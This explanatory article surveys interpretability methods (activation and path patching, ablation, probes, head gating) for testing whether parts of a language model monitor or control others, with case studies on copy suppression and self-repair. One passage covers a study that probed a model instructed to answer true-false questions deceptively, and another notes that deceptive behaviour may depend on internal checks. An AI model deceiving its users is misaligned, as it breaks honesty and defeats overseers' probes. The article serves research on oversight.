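# How interpretability research tests whether one part of a language model monitors or controls another

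## What would show that one component monitors or controls another

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look inside a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, for the parts that produce a particular behavior. Since 2022 they have reported parts that seem to act on other parts. Some lower the score of a word after earlier parts have raised it. Others have little effect until a nearby part fails, and a few seem to govern whether a chat model refuses a request. Such internal checks might be useful to people who oversee AI systems, and deceptive behavior might depend on them. Either way, it matters what the experiments establish, because it is much easier to say that one component "suppresses", "monitors" or "gates" another than to justify the claim.

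### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In simplified form, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions:

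h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the components added. A later component can therefore remove an earlier signal only by adding its opposite.

The attention step consists of many attention heads working in parallel, the parts of the model that move information between positions. A head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" from that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted sum of "values" from those positions to the current one. An earlier component can therefore alter a head by changing where it attends or what it copies.

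The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which another function turns into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that modern models also normalize the stream before each block, dividing it by a measure of its spread. A component that writes a very large vector therefore shrinks every other component's contribution to the normalized stream, even if it does not directly affect the answer.

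Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also work with features, which are directions in activation space that tend to track one interpretable property. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Heads, neurons, layers and features all count as components because a researcher can change each one separately.

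### What each tool can establish

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but not that any part of the model uses it.

Direct logit attribution measures how far a component directly pushes the output toward a given token, by multiplying the component's output by that token's unembedding vector. It needs no intervention, but it ignores any effect the component has through later components, which is a serious gap when studying control. A component that acts only by changing what a later one computes "never enters the ranking", according to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026). The same paper found that direct scores overstate the importance of late layers. The later half of its model scored about twice as high as the earlier half, yet removing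 the top 16 components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the earlier half. If a later head cancels a signal, the direct score can have the wrong sign, according to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026).

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or some other reference value. If the behavior breaks, the model in that state depended on the component. If the behavior doesn't break, the component may still be responsible for it in normal operation, because another component that is usually inactive can take over. Zero is also an arbitrary value that later layers may never receive in normal operation.

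Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving a model's activations on "The Louvre is in" and inserting one of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from Rome toward Paris, the patched component carries information about the landmark. It need not carry information about English or questions of location, because the two prompts share those. Researchers can patch in either direction, and the result in one direction doesn't imply the result in the other. "Noising" puts an activation from the altered prompt into the original run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behavior. "Denoising" puts the original activation into the altered run to test whether it is enough to restore the behavior.

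An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so it cannot show which later component passed the effect on. Path patching narrows it to one route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, indirect object identification, is still the field's standard test bed. The procedure goes as follows:

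1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and save both sets of activations.
2. Run the original again, taking one "sender" head's output from the altered run and holding every other head at its original value. Record what a chosen "receiver", such as the query of a later head, now gets.
3. Run the original a last time with only the receiver set to that recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference between the two names.

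MLPs recompute their outputs in step 2, so a "direct" path can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to claims about any set of paths.

All these interventions can create activations that the model never produces by itself. Such activations can switch on units or circuits that are inactive in normal runs but influence behavior under the intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call these hidden pathways in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. A researcher may then mistake a control route opened by the edit for one that the model normally uses.

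### Monitoring and controlling are different properties

If component B is active whenever component A is, B may be responding to A, or both may be responding to the same words in the prompt. Observation alone cannot distinguish these explanations. To test for monitoring, researchers change A's state while keeping the input text fixed, and B counts as a monitor of A if its activity changes as a result.

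To show that component B monitors component A, a researcher has to show that B's response depends on the information in A's state. Every later component reads from the shared residual stream, so almost any disturbance will change most of them a little. The researcher should therefore compare B's response to a change in A's state with its response to a disturbance of equal size but different content.

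A controller is a component whose state changes what another component does or how much that component's signal affects the output. The first kind of control is visible in the other component's activity, as when an earlier head alters a later head's query and so redirects its attention. The second kind leaves the other component's own output unchanged but cancels or rescales it afterwards. A gate is a controller that influences whether a signal or behavior gets through. A description of a gate must say whether it permits or blocks when active, a question that arises for the heads that seem to connect harm detection to refusal.

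A component may monitor another without affecting anything, and a controller may act on a signal without registering it. Merely opposing another component is not control. For example, a neuron that always subtracts 2 from the score of "Paris" works against whatever promotes "Paris", but it subtracts the same 2 when nothing promotes it.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a small case that meets both definitions. In a four-layer model, six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to one head in layer 0, and together they erase about 90 percent of its output. When the researchers stopped the layer-2 heads from copying that head's signal, on the same text, the amount of the signal left in the residual stream after layer 2's attention step rose from 0.12 to 0.91 of its original size. So the later heads respond to the early head and also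 determine how much of its signal survives. The paper describes this as memory management, so a component can apparently qualify as both monitor and controller just by clearing out another component's output.

### The four-run test

To find out whether one component changes how far another counts, a researcher can run the model four times on the same text, with both components present, with each one alone, and with neither. "Absent" means that a reference value replaces the component's normal output. If Y is the output measure, the interaction is

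I = Y(both present) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

This equals the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. Four invented cases illustrate it.

| Case | Both present | A only | B only | Neither | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| Each backs up the other | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Independent | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B cancels half of A's signal | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

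Suppose components A and B together raise a model's output by 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which components can combine. In an AND gate, neither component has any effect alone. In an OR gate, either one is enough to produce the full increase, so removing just one changes nothing, and a search that ablates one component at a time would miss both. In an ADDER gate, each component contributes independently, so A might add 2 and B add 1. They show that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising does the reverse. Most automated circuit searches use noising, so they tend to overlook redundancy.

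The fourth case is a counterweight, a component that opposes a signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Its interaction is negative, like a backup's, so only their separate outputs distinguish them. Adding the counterweight when A is present lowers the output from 5 to 3, whereas adding a backup never lowers the output.

The same ambiguity appears in real models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions between heads in GPT-2 small on the name task. (Its score for pairs has the opposite sign to I.) One head in layer 10 added only 0.05 to the correct name's lead in the intact model, but 0.31 once the main name-copying heads were removed, so I is negative, as it is for a backup. Another layer-10 head reduced that lead by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when a certain head in layer 8 was removed. I is negative here too,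 but because the layer-10 head does more harm when the layer-8 head is present.

The formula also applies to the interaction between one component and the rest of the model, where it explains why noising and denoising disagree. For one of the main name-copying heads, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring it alone in an altered run (denoising) raised the output by 2.575, while corrupting it in a normal run (noising) lowered the output by only 0.294. Subtracting the first effect from the second gives the interaction, −2.281. The head ranks first among the model's 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising.

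The value of I depends on some choices that are easy to overlook. One is the reference value. The two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the altered prompts only swapped the names, but at 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. Another is the unit of measurement. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences, because components add to logits and the same addition can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. If the outputs in the independent case above are logit differences between two possible answers, converting them to probabilities gives 0.98, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73. I is then about −0.12, which makes two unrelated components look like mild backups.

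Averaging across prompts can also mislead, because a pair of components that cooperates on some prompts and is redundant on others may have an average score near zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore scores cooperation and redundancy separately. Among ten heads from the name task, it found three that had almost no measured effect when patched alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

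### Which component controls which

I is symmetric in A and B. It can show that two components depend on each other's presence, but not which one is the controller, or even whether either acts on the other. The two components might instead feed a third that needs input from both.

Layer order partly determines which components can monitor or control others. Within one pass over a fixed text, information runs only from earlier layers to later ones. An earlier component can therefore change what a later one does, but a later component can only change how much the earlier one's output affects later computation, as the erasing heads in layer 2 do. Two heads in the same layer cannot act on each other, although their outputs can interact in a later component.

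Path patching can test whether a component actually influences a later one, which their order alone cannot establish. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, A affects the output through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Patching only the direct route from A to the output distinguishes them, because that route exists only in the second arrangement.

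Researchers can also swap states between two prompts to test whether A works by changing B. The prompts must put A and B in different states. Researchers insert A's state from the second prompt into a run on the first, once letting B change and once holding B at its original value. If A works by changing B, B's activity should shift when it is free to change, and most of the effect on the output should disappear when B is held fixed. Inserting B's state from the second prompt while leaving A alone should also reproduce much of the effect. If the output still changes with A when B is held fixed, A affects the output by another route, and the claim that it acts through B needs to be narrowed.

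### A decodable signal need not be a used one

Much of the evidence for internal monitoring begins with a probe, a classifier that researchers train to detect harm, error or falsehood from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains this information. But the probe's weights are separate from the model's, and the model's later layers may not respond to the direction the probe detects.

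Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that make up a truth probe are also the ones the model's answers depend on. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, with a prompt telling it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by their contribution to the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating these shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. The probe-only features still shifted the probe's reading more than the shared ones did. The flips did not make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements,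 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statement was true.

Other work shows that a model can encode the correct answer without using it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74 percent of the trials in which the model had just given a wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer tokens changed the count, even though probes could read little from them. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant.

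A signal that the model doesn't use may still be useful to an outside overseer, who can use a probe to detect it and trigger an alarm. To show that the model monitors itself, researchers must also find a component that responds to the signal.

### What a mechanistic claim has to show

Several papers from 2026 try to set a standard of proof. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow a three-rung ladder from the theory of causal inference. For a claim that component A controls component B, the lowest rung is the observation that A and B are active together. The middle rung is an intervention showing that changing A changes B, on average, over the tested prompts. The top rung concerns a single case, for example that the model would have refused a particular prompt had A been silent. Patching reaches the middle rung.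 The team compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. This count concerns wording, and some researchers surely meant their verbs loosely, but "this head gates refusal" is the kind of phrase that can be read too strongly.

Interventions also rest on assumptions that papers seldom state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a dedicated statement of these assumptions. They want authors to list the assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed.

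Even a sound intervention shows only that a component matters, not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds' song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, because sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to name the operation they think a component performs and to predict in advance which other quantities should change and which should not. For example, a component thought to suppress a signal should respond to that signal and not affect unrelated ones.

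For the experiments themselves, Barez and colleagues recommend four tests:

- **Necessity:** remove the component and measure what the behavior loses.
- **Sufficiency:** replace everything else with reference values and measure how much of the behavior remains.
- **Interchange:** swap its activations between inputs and check that the output follows.
- **Specificity:** check how far the intervention disturbs other behaviors.

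For the first two they ask for a comparison with random components of matched size.

Comparing an edit with a random one may not be enough to show that a model uses a particular piece of information. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the model uses the cue again when it explains its answer. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations identified the cued option almost perfectly, and editing along it changed the explanation step more than editing along a matched random direction did. But a direction fitted by the same procedure with scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect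 did not depend on which option the cue named.

Eftekharizadeh takes such a failure to mean "not established" only for the site, strength and measure tested. The model may still use the cue through a different subspace or components that nobody tested.

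## 2022 to 2025: attention heads that inhibit or suppress other heads

*Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 study that introduced path patching, describes two groups of attention heads that work against other parts of GPT-2 small. S-inhibition heads stop later heads from copying the wrong name. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, which other heads have promoted. The experiments show fairly clearly how the S-inhibition heads act on other heads, but the researchers could only guess why a trained model would contain negative name movers. A study of a single head provided most of the explanation a year later.

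### The circuit on one sentence

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, it scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. One way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one left over. The researchers found 26 heads that together do roughly this. In the example, the main ones act in the following order (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero):

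1. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two induction heads supply the same information by a longer route. They attend to the word after the first "John", where an earlier head has left a copy of the name.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward. The S stands for the subject of the sentence, John. Their output enters the queries of later heads.
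3. Also at "to", three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to earlier names and copy what they attend to. Because of the S-inhibition heads' output, their queries match "Mary" better than "John", so they raise the score of "Mary".
4. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score.

The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which matter mainly when the regular ones are missing.

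### How path patching showed which heads act on which

The researchers paired each sentence with an altered one that had the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. They worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct route from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the correct name's lead, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

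Next they asked which heads influence the name movers. They focused on the name movers' queries, because the name movers seemed to just copy their values, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much information about the task. Patching the four S-inhibition heads through this route reduced the lead. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then used the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver and traced the effect back to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

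The S-inhibition heads therefore qualify as controllers, because changing what they send to the name movers changes where the name movers attend, even though the text stays the same. They act as gates that block when active, keeping the repeated name from being copied. The name movers can't influence them within the same forward pass because the name movers are in later layers. But the patched route can run through MLPs, which the study did not investigate in detail.

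A further experiment tested whether the S-inhibition heads send a token signal ("avoid John") or a position signal ("avoid the name in that place"). The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on other sentences, chosen so that each signal was correct, inverted or, for the token signal, random. They then measured how far the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's.

| Token signal | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
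|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

lead ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or inverted token signal. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When both are inverted, the name movers copy "John", and the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. This is strong evidence of control, because the output follows the information the researchers inserted.

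The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in those heads caused at least 88 percent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Giving them a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8 percent of that drop.

The mechanism detects repetition, so it should fail more often when both names repeat. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening that names both people and the clause in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely in 23 percent of these passages, compared with 0.7 percent of the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

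The circuit does not fully account for how the model does the task. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, it kept 87 percent of the original lead. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. For some sets, the two results differed by as much as 3.09 logits, nearly the size of the original lead, so components outside the circuit must be able to contribute substantially.

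### The negative heads

A negative name mover looks like a name mover with its sign reversed. The researchers tested this using each head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. They fed in names and checked whether each name was among the five tokens the head would promote most. This happened more than 95 percent of the time for regular name movers and less than 20 percent of the time for an average head. When they flipped the matrix's sign, the rate was 98 percent for negative name movers and 12 percent for an average head.

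The 2022 team suggested that these heads might help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On the name task, though, the heads only reduce the right answer's lead. Researchers had to study them on ordinary text to find out whether they do anything useful.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, did this for head 10.7, which they call L10H7. They used OpenWebText, a public imitation of the data on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head works in three steps:

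1. Earlier components raise the score of "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. At "and", the head's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the score of "love", which leaves "war" as the top prediction.

*All's Fair in Love and Love*, the team's companion post, reports that the model continues with "love" instead if researchers ablate L10H7. The same process explains what the head does in the name task, where the name movers promote "Mary", a name already in the sentence, and L10H7 suppresses it. The head applies a general rule and has no special role in finding indirect objects. In these sentences, the rule makes the correct answer less likely, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

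McDougall and colleagues first looked for this rule in the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

They then set the head's query to the unembedding vector of one token, as though earlier layers were predicting only that token. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the head's strongest match was the same token. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so a head that simply matched similar vectors might give the same result. But the match was weaker when the team used the token's input representation as the query, so the head does seem to respond specifically to a prediction of the token.

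The head's behavior on real text fits this account. The team sampled from the 5 percent of cases where the head helped most, and these cases accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80 percent of the sample, the model was already predicting a word from the text, the head attended strongly to that word, and the word was among the ten the head suppressed most. The head also lowers the scores of related forms, so it can suppress "prison" after "prisons", for example.

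### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From that output they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own score. Averages replaced the rest. They then calculated

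share explained = 1 − (D after the partial ablation ÷ D after full ablation)

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the originals. A share of 100 percent would mean the partial ablation changed nothing. The share was 76.9 percent overall, and 88.1 percent in the 1 percent of cases where removing the head mattered most.

This is a high figure for one simple rule, but it depends on the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in the scores of unlikely tokens. The explained share was 82 percent when the team used the head's average effect on prediction error, but only 45 percent when they counted the size of each change regardless of direction. The attention and output restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a fairly high score is not enough to identify a copy suppressor.

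The account is weakest on what makes the head attend to a token. If the head responds only to how strongly the model is predicting a token, that token's direction in the residual stream should be enough to reproduce the head's attention. That direction alone recovered only 25 percent of the head's effect. The team raised this to 61 percent by adding directions for related words and fitting two extra numbers for each token. *All's Fair in Love and Love* lists this gap as the project's main limitation.

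### Does L10H7 monitor the name movers?

To qualify as a monitor, the head must respond when the name movers' state changes but the text stays the same. McDougall and colleagues tested this on the name task by replacing the input that the two negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The original sentence still contained "Mary" and "John", but the negative heads no longer attended much more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The difference in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The heads' usual preference for "Mary" therefore depends on the name movers' output, not just on the text.

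Another test helps show that the content of the signal matters. When the team added increasing amounts of name mover 9.9's output to the input of the negative heads' queries, those heads attended more to "Mary". Their attention to "Mary" also rose when the team added only the part of that output in the "Mary" direction. But when the team broke down L10H7's preference for "Mary", the rest of the output contributed slightly more than the "Mary" direction did, and they did not know what it represented.

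L10H7 therefore meets the definition of a monitor. It is also a controller, because it cancels part of the name movers' effect on the output. When a prediction is weaker, L10H7 attends less to the predicted token and suppresses it less, which is how the head contributes to self-repair.

This is monitoring in a limited sense. In the same sense, the name movers monitor the S-inhibition heads, because their attention changes with those heads' output. Many ordinary connections between components would also qualify. L10H7 is more interesting because it responds to what other components are predicting and then opposes it, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it detects whether the prediction is wrong. On ordinary text, L10H7 improved predictions on average, but it made them worse almost as often as it made them better.

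Campregher and colleagues, in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), found a similar limit in heads that seemed to favor facts over false statements in a prompt. The heads suppressed copying in general, and strengthening them could also suppress correct facts. Strengthening such a head to make a model more truthful could therefore make it less truthful on some prompts.

### Why a model might learn to suppress its own predictions

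One proposed benefit is better calibration, meaning that events to which the model gives a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. Once a model is nearly certain of the right token, more confidence barely reduces its training loss, but the loss from a wrong prediction keeps growing with confidence. A head that restrains strong predictions could therefore lower the loss overall. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 makes the model's predictions less concentrated and reduces its overconfidence, while most heads do the reverse. However, they wrote in an appendix that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which is the opposite of what this result implies. The calibration evidence is therefore less secure than the evidence for copy suppression itself. They also warned that better calibration might be a by-product rather than the reason such heads form.

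The team offered two other explanations. The heads might counteract crude copying that a model learns early in training, or they might correct a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises when a model uses the same matrix for input and output. The second cannot be the full explanation, because the team also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, a family of open models that use separate matrices.

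The idea about early copying can also be tested on Pythia, because its developers released snapshots from throughout training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that these models go through a period when they usually choose the wrong name on the name task. At training step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 32 percent of the time, well below chance. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name. When the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with averages, the correct name gained 0.80 logits relative to the wrong one.

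The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive at that point, with less than 1 percent of its attention on the name's second occurrence. A thousand steps later, 85 percent of its attention was there, and the model's answers were recovering. Dahiya and Blondin then put the head's fully trained weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The correct name's lead rose from −0.75 to +0.85 logits, 35 percent of the way to its final value. In two larger Pythia models, the same change closed 68 and 41 percent of the gap.

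This supports the idea that suppression develops after copying and helps to correct it. It does not show that copying caused the suppression head to form, because testing that would require changing how copying develops during training. These experiments also do not show that the head responds to the copying heads in the way that L10H7 responds to the name movers. The Pythia head lowers the score of the wrong name, whereas L10H7 lowers the score of the right one.

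### Suppression in larger models

In GPT-2 medium, the two heads whose attention patterns best matched that of L10H7 in GPT-2 small were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name. But *All's Fair in Love and Love* reports finding no head in larger models that was as clear an example of copy suppression as L10H7.

Newer models do have heads that help lower an answer's score. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, on pairs of prompts in which negation changes the model's answer. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the researchers restored one head's contribution from the answer tokens to its value without negation. The log-probability of the original answer rose by 0.129, while that of the new answer fell by only 0.028. In one example, the head suppressed "Red" but promoted words related to "black", although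 the model's new answer was "Blue". So a head may help suppress one answer without selecting its replacement.

In the 4-billion-parameter version, restoring five selected heads shifted the balance between the two answers by 29.5 percent, compared with 12.0 percent for random heads. The selected heads matter, but restoring almost any five heads produces part of the shift.

### Scoring all heads together

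The earlier studies all began with a particular task or a suspicious head. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to search for helpful and harmful heads without a prior theory of what they do. The researchers multiply each head's output by a coefficient between 0, which removes the head, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust all the coefficients together to improve its predictions on a dataset. The researchers add these coefficients themselves, so the coefficients are not evidence that the model contains gates of its own.

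A coefficient near 1 is ambiguous, because the head might be useful or might simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the coefficients twice from the same starting point, minimizing

loss = −Σ log P(correct text) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(g)

Here g is a head's coefficient and σ⁻¹ is an increasing function of g. The second term pushes every coefficient toward 1 when λ is positive and toward 0 when λ is negative. The push is weak enough that it mainly changes the coefficients of heads that have little effect on the predictions.

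| Type of head | Pushed toward 1 | Pushed toward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | stays high | stays high |
| Interfering | stays low | stays low |
| Irrelevant | goes high | goes low |

Unlike ablating heads one at a time, the method can detect when two heads are redundant, like the inputs to an OR gate. When it pushes all coefficients toward 0, it can discard either head, but not both, without harming the predictions. The remaining head then counts as facilitating, though a different run may keep the other one.

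Nam and colleagues found signs of this in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, running the method ten times on each of three tasks. They labeled 84 percent of heads as facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few heads got the same label every time. For any model and task, at most 1.3 percent of heads interfered in every run. Ablations generally confirmed the labels, since removing facilitating heads hurt performance and removing interfering heads improved it. But those tests left the other heads at their fitted settings, so a label describes a head's effect under those settings.

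In a variant of the method, the researchers looked for heads that one version of a task needs and another does not. They fitted coefficients to preserve performance when a prompt gives examples and destroy it when the prompt gives instructions. On a task held out from the fitting, turning singular words into plurals, accuracy with examples fell only from 98 to 92 percent, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98 percent to zero. The reverse experiment separated the two versions less cleanly. Accuracy with examples fell to zero as intended, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21 percent.

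Causal head gating identifies heads that hurt performance, but not what they compute or which other heads they affect. An interfering head might be a copy suppressor responding to an earlier prediction, or might push toward the wrong answer regardless of what other heads do.

Han-yu Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) helps separate these possibilities. Wang gave three Pythia models four number pairs labeled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked them to label a fifth. Some attention heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct label, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, opposed it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two types of rule and all three models.

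In the smallest model, on one type of rule, removing the writer heads lowered the correct label's lead in log-probability by 0.25. Removing the canceller heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both sets left it almost unchanged. An experiment that only removed both sets together would have missed these two effects.

These figures also allow a four-run test. The cancellers reduce the lead by 0.29 when the writers are present and by about 0.25 when the writers are removed, so the interaction is only −0.04. Across all six combinations of model and rule type, it lies between −0.04 and +0.09. If the cancellers acted mainly in response to the writers, most of their effect should have disappeared when the writers were removed. They seem to oppose the correct label largely independently of the writers, though they might still respond to components outside that group. Their role also depends on the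 task. One group that acted as cancellers on a labeling task supported the correct answer when Wang asked the model for antonyms.

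## Since 2022: backup components and the dispute over self-repair

Removing a component from a language model often does less damage than the component's apparent role would suggest, because later components change their output and partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair and disagree about its cause. Models may contain backups, which are components that do little until another component fails. Alternatively, later components that were already opposing the removed component's signal may have less to oppose, so that nothing takes over its role. The difference matters for internal monitoring because a true backup must somehow detect that another component has failed, whereas an opposing component only has to respond to the strength of a signal, as L10H7 does.

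### From backup name movers to the Hydra effect

The first clear example came from the name task. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported that when GPT-2 small's name movers were removed, the eight backup name movers began copying the correct name to the output. Removal meant replacing the name movers' outputs with averages over the altered sentences with three unrelated names, which deletes the information about which name to copy but keeps the information that a name should come next. The paper tentatively attributed the backups to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it cannot rely on any one of them.

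McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top token, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because this replacement removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

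To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effects of the later layers again. In some examples, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top token, lowered it less after the ablation.

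A toy model in the same paper shows why ablation alone cannot distinguish these two changes. In this model, an early component normally writes a value u, and the output adds what this component writes to what a later component writes.

| Case | Later component, early one present | Later component, early one ablated | Output in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover | 0 | u | u |

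In both cases the early component has a direct effect of u, and ablating it doesn't change the model's output. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the later component does in the intact model.

In Chinchilla's middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation across prompts. But almost all the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs, so the paper's strongest statistical evidence is mostly for weaker opposition rather than for another component taking over.

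These MLPs qualify as monitors because they respond to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues point out that neurons in such layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, since they respond to the model's own computation. They do not establish why a model would learn to compensate for ablations that never happen in normal use. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that can cope with the damage, but they did not test this.

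### Two causes that need no backup

McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

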